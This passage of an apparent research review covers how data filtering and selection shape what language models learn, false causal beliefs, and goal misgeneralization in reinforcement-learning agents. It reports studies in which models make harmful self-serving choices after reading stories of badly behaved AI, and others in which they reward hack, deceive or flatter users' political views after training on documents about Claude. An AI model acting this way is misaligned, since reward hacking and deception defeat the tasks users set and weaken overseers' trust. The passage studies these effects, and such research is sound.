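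If we multiply the fraction over every token in a document, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the document's final chance of passing the filter divided by the average chance for all documents. This ratio fixes the filter's total effect on the document, which is concentrated on the tokens that changed its chance of passing. If the first paragraph already shows that a page is the kind of news report the filter always keeps, the filter hardly changes predictions for the rest of the page. The effect is greatest near the start of a document, where the prefix reveals little, and on the words the filter looks for.

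Discarding documents at random doesn't change which continuations a model learns to expect after a given prefix, and neither does a filter that depends only on information in the prefix. Filtering by web address usually does, because the address isn't part of the text and the same prefix tends to continue differently on different websites. The same equation applies when developers filter a model's own outputs, although the model then affects what text is available to filter.

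Whether the change caused by filtering counts as bias depends on the population of interest. Developers who filter a corpus usually don't want a model of the whole web, so they intend some of the change, and the problems come from the parts they didn't intend.

### Filters for quality

The developers of GPT-3 chose much of its training text with a quality filter. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by Reddit users from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and then favoured pages that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

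The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a 14-point rise in the share of people living in urban areas. Together, the measured traits of schools and their areas explained only 14 per cent of the variation in scores between schools. Topic mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

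The filter's scores didn't track accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores of about 10,000 articles from reliable news outlets with those of nearly 8,000 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference. The scores also didn't track other judgements of writing very well. In essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

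A filter trained on professional writing predictably favours people who write in that style. The theory of selection also predicts that topic and school location can be correlated among the articles the filter keeps, even if they were unrelated before filtering. Suppose the filter keeps 10 per cent of food articles from rural schools and 15 per cent of those from city schools, and that both rates are 35 points higher for politics articles, at 45 and 50 per cent. The selection factor is then (0.50 × 0.10)/(0.45 × 0.15) = 0.74. If each kind of school wrote as many articles about politics as about food, 82 per cent of the kept rural articles would be about politics, compared with 77 per cent of the city ones. A model trained on them could wrongly learn that rural students are more interested in politics. Gururangan and colleagues didn't train a language model on the filtered text, so this remains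 a prediction.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how well their models predicted text in general. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50 per cent of the tokens, and the strictest kept 2 per cent. They then trained models of several sizes, often with many passes over the same data, and tested them on three other collections of text.

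For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered datasets gave better results than the unfiltered one, however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered data eventually gave better results than all five filtered datasets, even though the test collections were filtered web pages, educational texts and model-generated text, which are closer to what the filters keep. Large models even improved when the researchers added documents with their words shuffled into random order.

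The next-token equation helps explain why unfiltered data did so little harm. A large model can often tell from the prefix whether it is reading an article or junk, so the junk barely affects its predictions for articles. It should be unable to do this at the start of a document, where there is no prefix. Mohri and colleagues found this when they added twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The resulting model was better on whole documents but lost its advantage on the first token. A small model can't represent both kinds of text well and must compromise between them. The theory doesn't predict that unfiltered data would be better, however, because that gain comes from having more text to learn from.

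Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that resembles good text but gives wrong answers, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. When they searched Common Crawl for pages about exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Filtering is still worthwhile when computing power is limited. They estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool would outperform training on data selected by one standard filter only with about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as they believe the largest training runs now use. Because they measured how well models predict on average, their results don't show whether unfiltered data creates more or fewer false associations than filtered data.

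### Removing a topic or a tone

Developers also filter text to keep a model from learning something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In the remaining documents, one listed term never followed another, which is the most extreme form of the effect that the next-token equation describes.

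Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them on harmless questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge. The tests contained a shortcut, since always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge showed no clear decline. Even after further training on 300 million tokens about the removed topic to restore the knowledge, the filtered models still performed worse than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

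The models' ignorance is expected from the theory, since a dataset can't teach a relation for inputs it doesn't cover. The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filter had removed facts from the training data without removing the models' ability to read about them. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so many documents, many of them harmless, may have side effects that standard tests miss.

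Filtering has been less dependable for other targets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific field has lasting effects, but removing toxic text or a narrow scientific topic does not. It also cites a test in which a filter was ineffective for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. Such results are hard to compare because developers rarely disclose how much they removed.

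In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to a clean corpus instead of filtering it out. They trained models with about a billion parameters, keeping the amount of clean text constant and adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. As the share of 4chan posts grew, the models wrote more toxic text but also became better at recognising it.

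The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity during text generation. With this adjustment, models trained on some 4chan posts produced less toxic text than models trained on none, and kept more of their general ability. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples may represent toxicity in nearly the same way as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages those concepts. When the researchers trained a very small model on artificial sequences, a rare pattern's representation overlapped less with the others as they added more examples of it.

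The theory of selection correctly predicts that the untreated models would become more toxic, because toxic words became more common in their data. It also suggests why models trained on a clean corpus are worse at recognising toxicity, since the corpus lacks examples that would separate toxic text from text that merely shares its subject. But the theory describes only the data, so it doesn't predict how easily someone could later remove a behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but works less well for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular facts. That would explain why the results differ, but none of these experiments compared filtering of knowledge and of tendencies under the same conditions.

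### Stories about AI

According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which Alex Turner set out in 2025, a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power becomes more likely to act that way itself. Selection could contribute to this, because fiction and news may overrepresent machines that misbehave, which make better stories than machines that work as intended.

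*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis by training four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a word-based filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two learned from unfiltered text plus millions of documents written by other language models, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and asked it to choose between a safe action and a harmful one that would serve its own interests. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

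| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories covered the same situations as the article questions, so scores on those questions partly reflect direct practice. The researchers wrote no stories for the textbook questions, but the good examples had nearly as large an effect on those scores.

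A theory about proportions in the data correctly predicts that removing accounts of harmful AI and adding good examples would each lower the rate of harmful choices. It doesn't predict how large the effects are. Adding good stories lowered the rate on article questions by 36 points, while adding the same amount of bad stories raised it by only 6 and had no effect on textbook questions. The theory also couldn't predict what the filtered model would do, since that model had seen almost no text about an AI in such situations and had to extrapolate from something else. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good stories showed an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, which the filtered corpus couldn't teach.

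Timing mattered as well as quantity. In one comparison, models saw the good stories at different stages and then all received the same post-training. Models that saw the stories throughout made harmful choices 13.2 per cent of the time. Models that saw about a tenth as many, all in a short extra stage at the end of base training, did so 15.2 per cent of the time. The theory of selection treats a dataset as an unordered collection, so it cannot represent this difference in timing.

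After post-training, and with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on good stories still chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the unfiltered model, although it had done worse before post-training. Tice and colleagues compare this with the 4chan experiments, in which training on bad text made a behaviour easier to correct later. They trained only one model of each kind, and their post-training was simpler than that of leading developers. Their test measures which of two actions a model picks for an AI assistant, not what the model believes about AI.

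## Does a model that learns a false pattern hold a false causal belief?

A model can rely on a false pattern without being wrong about what causes what. We can say that a model believes A causes B if it answers or acts as if it expected an intervention on A to change B. An intervention sets A from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. This criterion concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not models have beliefs in the way people do.

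For example, a model trained only on web pages that are well written or on topic should predict that a badly written page is on topic. If someone then tells the model that an editor has corrected that page's spelling and grammar, it should remain just as confident, because editing doesn't change the topic. A model with a false causal belief would lower its estimate to 50 per cent, the rate among the well-written pages in its training data. It might also add spelling mistakes to another page if someone asked it to make that page more relevant.

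Most tests for shortcuts can't detect a false causal belief. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on chest X-rays, their network's estimates changed greatly, but nothing in its input indicated that anyone had intervened. The network processed each edited image as it would a new patient's X-ray, so the test showed only that it used the markers as evidence. Similarly, McMilin's language models could assign higher probabilities to female pronouns in sentences with later dates without holding the belief that changing the date would change anyone's gender. To test for a causal belief, researchers have to tell the model about an intervention or let it intervene. They also have to ask more than one question, because a model that holds a belief should give compatible answers when the wording changes.

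### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model that predicts perfectly can acquire a false causal belief once it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns from records of these games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

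The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. When it watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. Now suppose its developers let the model choose. It opens each box half the time, as the expert did, and whichever box it picks, it predicts

P(prize | a) = 1

where a is the chosen box. But the model chose without knowing where the prize was, so the correct answer is

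P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The prize's location is a confounder in the recordings because it affected both the expert's choice and the result. It did not affect the model's choice, yet the model treats that choice as evidence of the location. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They point out that the model's certainty would be correct if choosing a box determined where the prize was. The model acts as if its choice put the prize in the box, so it meets the criterion for a false causal belief.

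Selection could produce the same recordings without an expert. Suppose players open boxes at random and a curator keeps only the games they win. The prize's location and the player's choice both affect whether a game enters the dataset, and they always match in the games the curator keeps. A model trained on those games would also predict a win every time, but it would win only half the time.

The error doesn't require such extreme data. In another of the paper's examples, a player chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Let θ be the best machine, a the machine played and o the result. A model that has just played a machine itself should update its estimate of θ using

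P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A self-deluded model instead uses

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The extra term, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would have played that machine. Suppose the model's first play is on machine 3. Its estimates of the chance that machine 3 is the best would then be:

| | Self-deluded model | Correct estimate |
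|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After playing, before seeing the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a loss | 33% | 8% |
| After a win | 82% | 43% |

A loss should lower the model's confidence in machine 3, but the self-deluded model's confidence in it ends up higher than before it played. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for twenty rounds per run. In two runs, the self-deluded model mostly played a wrong machine. In one of these, it played the same machine 19 times and won only five rounds. The corrected model had mostly settled on the best machine by the end of each run.

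A language model faces the same problem in conversation, because each word it generates is an action. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, and then reads that guess as though someone who had seen the menu wrote it, it treats the guess as evidence that the restaurant serves them. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the conversation contains enough information to determine the facts that the model can't observe directly. Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert shows what the expert would have done at each step. Recordings alone can't provide this, because they don't show what would have happened after a different choice.

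### What robust agents must know

Some agents can't perform well without correct causal knowledge. Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide each morning whether to cover a market stall. Low readings usually precede rain. If the agent learns that a child has turned the needle to "low", it should ignore the reading, but an agent that believed low readings caused rain would cover the stall. To decide well both with and without tampering, the agent has to distinguish a sign of rain from a cause of it.

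Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A "local intervention" sets or alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. If an agent decides well after any local intervention, and after any random mixture of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal diagram, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the agent's payoff.

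The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose covering the stall is worthwhile if the chance of rain exceeds 50 per cent, and someone will make it rain with probability q. On a day without a barometer, the agent starts covering the stall when q reaches 3/8. If r is the natural chance of rain, then 3/8 + (5/8)r = 1/2, so the agent is acting as if r is 20 per cent. An observer who knew the agent's payoffs could work this out from its decisions alone.

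The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how likely different conditions are, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the conditions that determine its utility. This covers classification but excludes most games and robotics, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend the result. The agent is also told which intervention has occurred, which makes its task easier, so an agent that could manage without this information would need at least as much causal knowledge. The theorem holds for all but a few finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects only the spread of the utility and not its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

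An agent that isn't robust must decide badly after some intervention, but the theorem doesn't show why. The agent may have a false causal belief, or it may have learned nothing about what causes what. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have less complete causal knowledge. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that an optimal agent that maximizes only its immediate reward need not learn how its actions change the world.

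The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and that data on features and labels alone are generally not enough to tell which causes the other. They list introducing selection bias as one of the changes that interventions don't naturally represent, so the theorem doesn't cover a move from filtered to unfiltered web pages.

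### Learning about causes from text

Language models learn mostly from text, without intervening in the world it describes. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations almost never determine the effects of interventions unless causal assumptions are added. But people often write their causal assumptions down. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because both depend on wealth. In the paper's simplified version, a quarter of all countries have many laureates, and the share works out to half among countries that eat a lot of chocolate. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. A model can predict this correctly if it has read that wealth explains the link.

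Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only by repeating causal facts from their training text. They tested this with 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45 per cent correctly, and two other models answered 50 and 20 per cent correctly. After seeing worked examples, GPT-3 answered all of them correctly. GPT-4 did so without examples, although an earlier version of the questions may have been in its training data.

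GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It could hardly have read the answers, so it must have combined the statements in the question. That goes beyond repeating facts but isn't the same as discovering causes from data. The conjecture itself remains open. Confirming it would require identifying the causal facts behind a model's training text and showing that repeating them was the best way to reduce training error, which Zečević and colleagues consider infeasible, or nearly so.

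If the conjecture is right, a correlation created by filtering wouldn't be enough to give a language model a false causal belief. The model would also have to be trained on false causal statements. Selection would then matter mainly by affecting which causal statements people publish and which ones developers keep in the training data.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show that models can learn more than this from records of other people's actions. They trained an agent to imitate an expert in small simulated systems of five variables, A to E, each with a new causal diagram. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly.

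The researchers then let the agent act in systems where D had the strongest influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward, whereas a model that had learned the training pattern as a causal fact would have ignored D. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched rules based on correlation. Observing the variables without experimenting wasn't enough. The missing cases in the training data didn't give this agent a false causal belief, because it had also learned from that data how to test what causes what.

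This is consistent with the result about self-delusion. In the prize game, the expert knew something that the recordings left out. Here, the recordings showed the experiments the expert used to learn how each system worked, so the agent could follow the same steps.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a text game in which one of three features (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four examples of experiments in which only two of the features mattered. Chinchilla could discover that the third mattered in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. They argue that text from the internet isn't purely observational, because it includes reports of experiments and explanations of their results. They caution that their systems were small and that confounding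 remains a problem for anyone learning about causes, including scientists.

Scale alone might not remove causal confusion, because a larger dataset can still leave out a hidden cause. Suppose a model's training data records who carries an umbrella and who takes a taxi, but not the weather. People with umbrellas take taxis 60 per cent of the time when it rains and 10 per cent of the time when it is dry. If it rains on 80 per cent of the occasions when people carry umbrellas, half of those carrying one will take a taxi. In a city where it rains on only 20 per cent of such occasions, the figure is 20 per cent. More data from the first city would only bring the model's estimate closer to 50 per cent, which is wrong for the second. A model used to increase taxi bookings might also act on the correlation by handing out umbrellas, which wouldn't increase bookings in either city.

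One reply is that text usually contains other clues. A large model can infer from a mention of puddles that it was raining, and it can learn from books that rain causes both behaviours. It could then use the correlation for prediction and the causal explanation for questions about interventions. A false causal explanation may also become harder to maintain as the model has to account for more data. But several hidden causes may fit the same text, and without experiments or suitable labels the model may be unable to tell which is real. Further training after deployment could help if it shows the model the effects of its own actions, but if it only adds observations, the model may replace one misleading correlation with another.

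### What models say about causes

Several experiments have tested whether language models infer causes where the evidence shows none. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked three models to write news headlines for 100 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote causal headlines for about a third of the abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. All three wrote more causal headlines when the request wrongly described the finding as causal. These results are weak evidence that the models held false causal beliefs, because a model may just be imitating journalists, who often exaggerate in headlines.

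In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked the same three models to rate the effectiveness of treatments from 0 (no effect) to 100. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed between 20 and 100 patients, who recovered equally often with and without the treatment. The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude and 33 for Gemini. Knowledge of real medicines doesn't explain these ratings, because the models rated invented treatments at least as highly. But every scenario described a useless treatment, so the experiment couldn't show whether the ratings would rise for one that worked. A model that avoids the ends of a scale would produce similar results without any belief about the treatment.

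In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked nine models and a group of people to read two ambiguous stories, one of them about a surge in a coworker's emails and a promotion decision. Participants rated how strongly the events were connected from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People gave an average rating of 4.3, the models 5.4, and GPT-5.2, the newest model, 6.2. When the researchers changed the order of events to count against a connection, the four models they retested gave ratings of about 2.6. With direct evidence for a connection, the ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7.0. The models' ratings therefore depended on the evidence, and 4 may not be the only reasonable rating for a story that suggests a connection.

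Another of their tasks is harder to interpret. Participants read 18 good and 8 bad reports about one group, and 9 good and 4 bad reports about a smaller one, then chose a teammate from one of the groups. The proportion of good reports is the same for both groups, so Mai and colleagues treat any preference for the larger group as an illusion. People chose the smaller group 46 per cent of the time and the models 15 per cent. But someone who starts with no view about either group should slightly prefer the larger one, because by Bayes' rule its members have a 68 per cent chance of behaving well, compared with 67 per cent for the smaller group. Someone who always chose the better option would therefore never choose the smaller group.

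Better evidence comes from a control in which the larger group had a worse record, with 16 good and 8 bad reports. The same calculation now narrowly favours the smaller group, but four models chose that group only 22 to 35 per cent of the time. However, the calculation's result depends on its starting assumption, and a somewhat more cautious assumption would still favour the larger group.

These experiments all put the pattern in the prompt, so they don't show what a model learns from its training data. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* comes closer by fine-tuning Llama 2 on statements about the order of 100 invented events, always mentioning the earlier event first. When a test used the same order, as in "event 1 causes event 2", the model chose the correct causal relation 93 per cent of the time. When the test reversed the order, as in "event 2 is caused by event 1", it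 was right only 2 per cent of the time, because it almost always preferred "event 1 is caused by event 2". The model had learned which event to mention first, but its answers don't show a stable causal belief, since they reversed cause and effect when the wording changed. Varying the order in a tenth of the training data reduced this habit, and the models then tended to assume that earlier events caused later ones.

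### What models do after reading claims

A model's actions can provide stronger evidence of what it believes than its answers. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied how claims about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, affect a model's behaviour. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. Both sets used related keywords about equally often, so the subject matter alone was unlikely to explain a difference in behaviour between models trained on one set and models trained on the other.

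The researchers then gave the models tasks that might lead them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone. The table shows the results for one of the most capable models.

| Training documents | Responses with reward hacking | Responses with reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude often hacks rewards | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude never hacks rewards | 3.5% | 2.2% |

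The last row is the most relevant to causal belief. Some of those documents said that following the user's intentions was the best way to earn reward, which is a causal claim. After training on them, the model reasoned about reward more often but hacked it less. We would expect this if the model had accepted the claim and acted on it, but it could also have been imitating the character in the documents. The researchers didn't distinguish between these explanations.

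One of the other models, however, didn't hack rewards more often after reading that Claude did. More realistic post-training removed most of the worst behaviour, including nearly all the increase in deception, but smaller effects on reward hacking and on flattering users' political views sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that they used far more documents on the subject than a model would normally encounter.

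None of these experiments trained a model on data selected by a common effect and then tested its beliefs about an intervention. A simple test using the prize game would be to train one model on every game played by random players and another on only the games that the players won, then ask each model how often it would win if it chose a box itself. The theory predicts that the first model would answer 50 per cent. If the second answered 100 per cent, and bet accordingly when allowed to play, selection would have given it a false causal belief.

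## When does a proxy feature become the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent capably pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. It can do more harm than a breakdown in the agent's abilities, because a capable agent can carry out the wrong task well, while a confused one may just get stuck. Most of the first demonstrations, from 2021 and 2022, used small neural networks playing simple games, where researchers can easily separate two goals that always coincided in training.

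### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that it earns more reward. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. A program generated many different levels, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

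When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills. The researchers also worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin still had some influence.

Agents missed far fewer coins when just 2 per cent of the coins in their training levels were in random places, and fewer still when that share was larger.

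The agents in these experiments had two parts: an actor, which chooses each move, and a critic, which helps train the actor by estimating how much reward will follow. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Its estimates were much higher there than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor, however, had learned to move right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall.

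Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from no goal by comparing how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid game, the path of an agent heading for the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable if the agent was pursuing a reward. For an agent that got stuck, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 7 per cent. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires low reward in the new environment, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't formally define "low".

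### CoinRun as a selected dataset

According to Shah and colleagues, CoinRun puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level by default. No levels were filtered out, but the training levels are the same as if a program had placed coins at random and a filter had kept only the levels with the coin at the end. The coin's position and the end of the level are independent before this imaginary filter and perfectly associated after it. Whether a level passes depends on both, so the selection variable is a collider.

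This is input-only selection, because the filter uses only the layout of the level. Touching the coin earns 10 points in any level, so the filter doesn't distort how the reward depends on the full state of the game, but no training case distinguishes the two goals.

| What happens | Reward | Found in training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touches the coin at the end of the level | 10 | Yes |
| Agent touches the coin somewhere else | 10 | No |
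| Agent reaches the end without touching the coin | 0 | No |
| Agent does neither | 0 | Yes |

A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would give the same score on every training level. As with the stars and moons, the theory of selection predicts this ambiguity but not which rule the model will learn.

As with the restaurant reviews, the type of selection depends on what counts as the input. Suppose a level has 20 equally likely places for the coin. The coin would be at the far end in 5 per cent of unfiltered levels but in all of the training levels. For an agent that used only its own position as input, the selection would be label-dependent, and reaching the end would always coincide with reward in training but usually would not in unfiltered levels.

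Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are best for both throughout training. Training in such an environment can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal if the two goals require very different behaviour elsewhere and the training method does not favour any among agents that do equally well in training. The proof shows only that this can happen, and real training methods do favour some solutions over others.

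In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. If all the verdicts in training are correct, the model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two differ only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, every fully capable agent would predict the engineer's verdict.

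Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels adds cases where it isn't at the end, so getting the coin and running to the end no longer fit the data equally well as goals. But an agent that always ran to the end would still earn the full reward in at least 98 per cent of levels. The theory doesn't predict that so few exceptions would be enough to teach the intended goal, and in some other games they weren't.

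### Proxies in other environments

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent with cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training made the agent rely less on location, but it still relied on it somewhat until the region was quite large.

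An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that matches the intended goal only imperfectly. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because it encountered them more often than it earned reward.

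Shah and colleagues showed that leaving out the later part of a game can have a similar effect. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters. They trained it on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem. Even the short games had enough information to distinguish the goals, because the agent earned reward for apples and never for shields. An agent can therefore learn a wrong goal that its training data contradict, if pursuing that goal loses little reward during training.

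An agent's own behaviour can also leave gaps in its data, even when no developer chooses that data. In a game about chopping trees, trees grew back more slowly when fewer remained. At first, the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always earned more reward, and it rarely encountered a forest that was almost bare. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

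Shah and colleagues also found a failure in a setting that nobody had designed to produce one. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of skill.

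Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were consistent with the goal of asking at least one question, though the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

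### Which goal an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. In one test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents. It found that the original game shrank its images before passing them to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The gem was therefore easier to see as well as being the right colour. In a simpler maze built without this difference, most agents still preferred the gem to the red line.

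The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents preferred the line to the gem. This is probably because a digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that looks for the goal in the green channel would find a green line much like a yellow one. An agent that uses the red channel can detect the yellow gem more easily than the green line. Either channel was enough to find the yellow line in training, so the choice was arbitrary.

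The 100 agents in this test differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. In another test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Since the same program generated the levels for all 512 agents, no one could have predicted from the distribution of training data which agent would be the exception. An agent's choice of colour channel, measured by whether it preferred a green or a red line, accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

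In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes in a maze, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. But Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so the design alone can't explain which feature an agent follows. Brown and Young's images were twice as wide and high as Langosco and colleagues' images, which may have made shapes easier to recognise, though neither study tested this.

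The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the calculation, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. They also trained some agents on one goal and then on another, and found that features of the first goal kept some of their value.

They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises those values until the goal's value reaches a fixed total, and more noticeable features receive a larger share of each increase. Suppose the total is 100, and shape receives four-fifths of each increase and colour one-fifth.

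| | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the cross shape | 80 | 80 |
| Value of the ring shape | 0 | 64 |
| Value of red | 20 | 36 |
| Total for a red cross | 100 | 116 |
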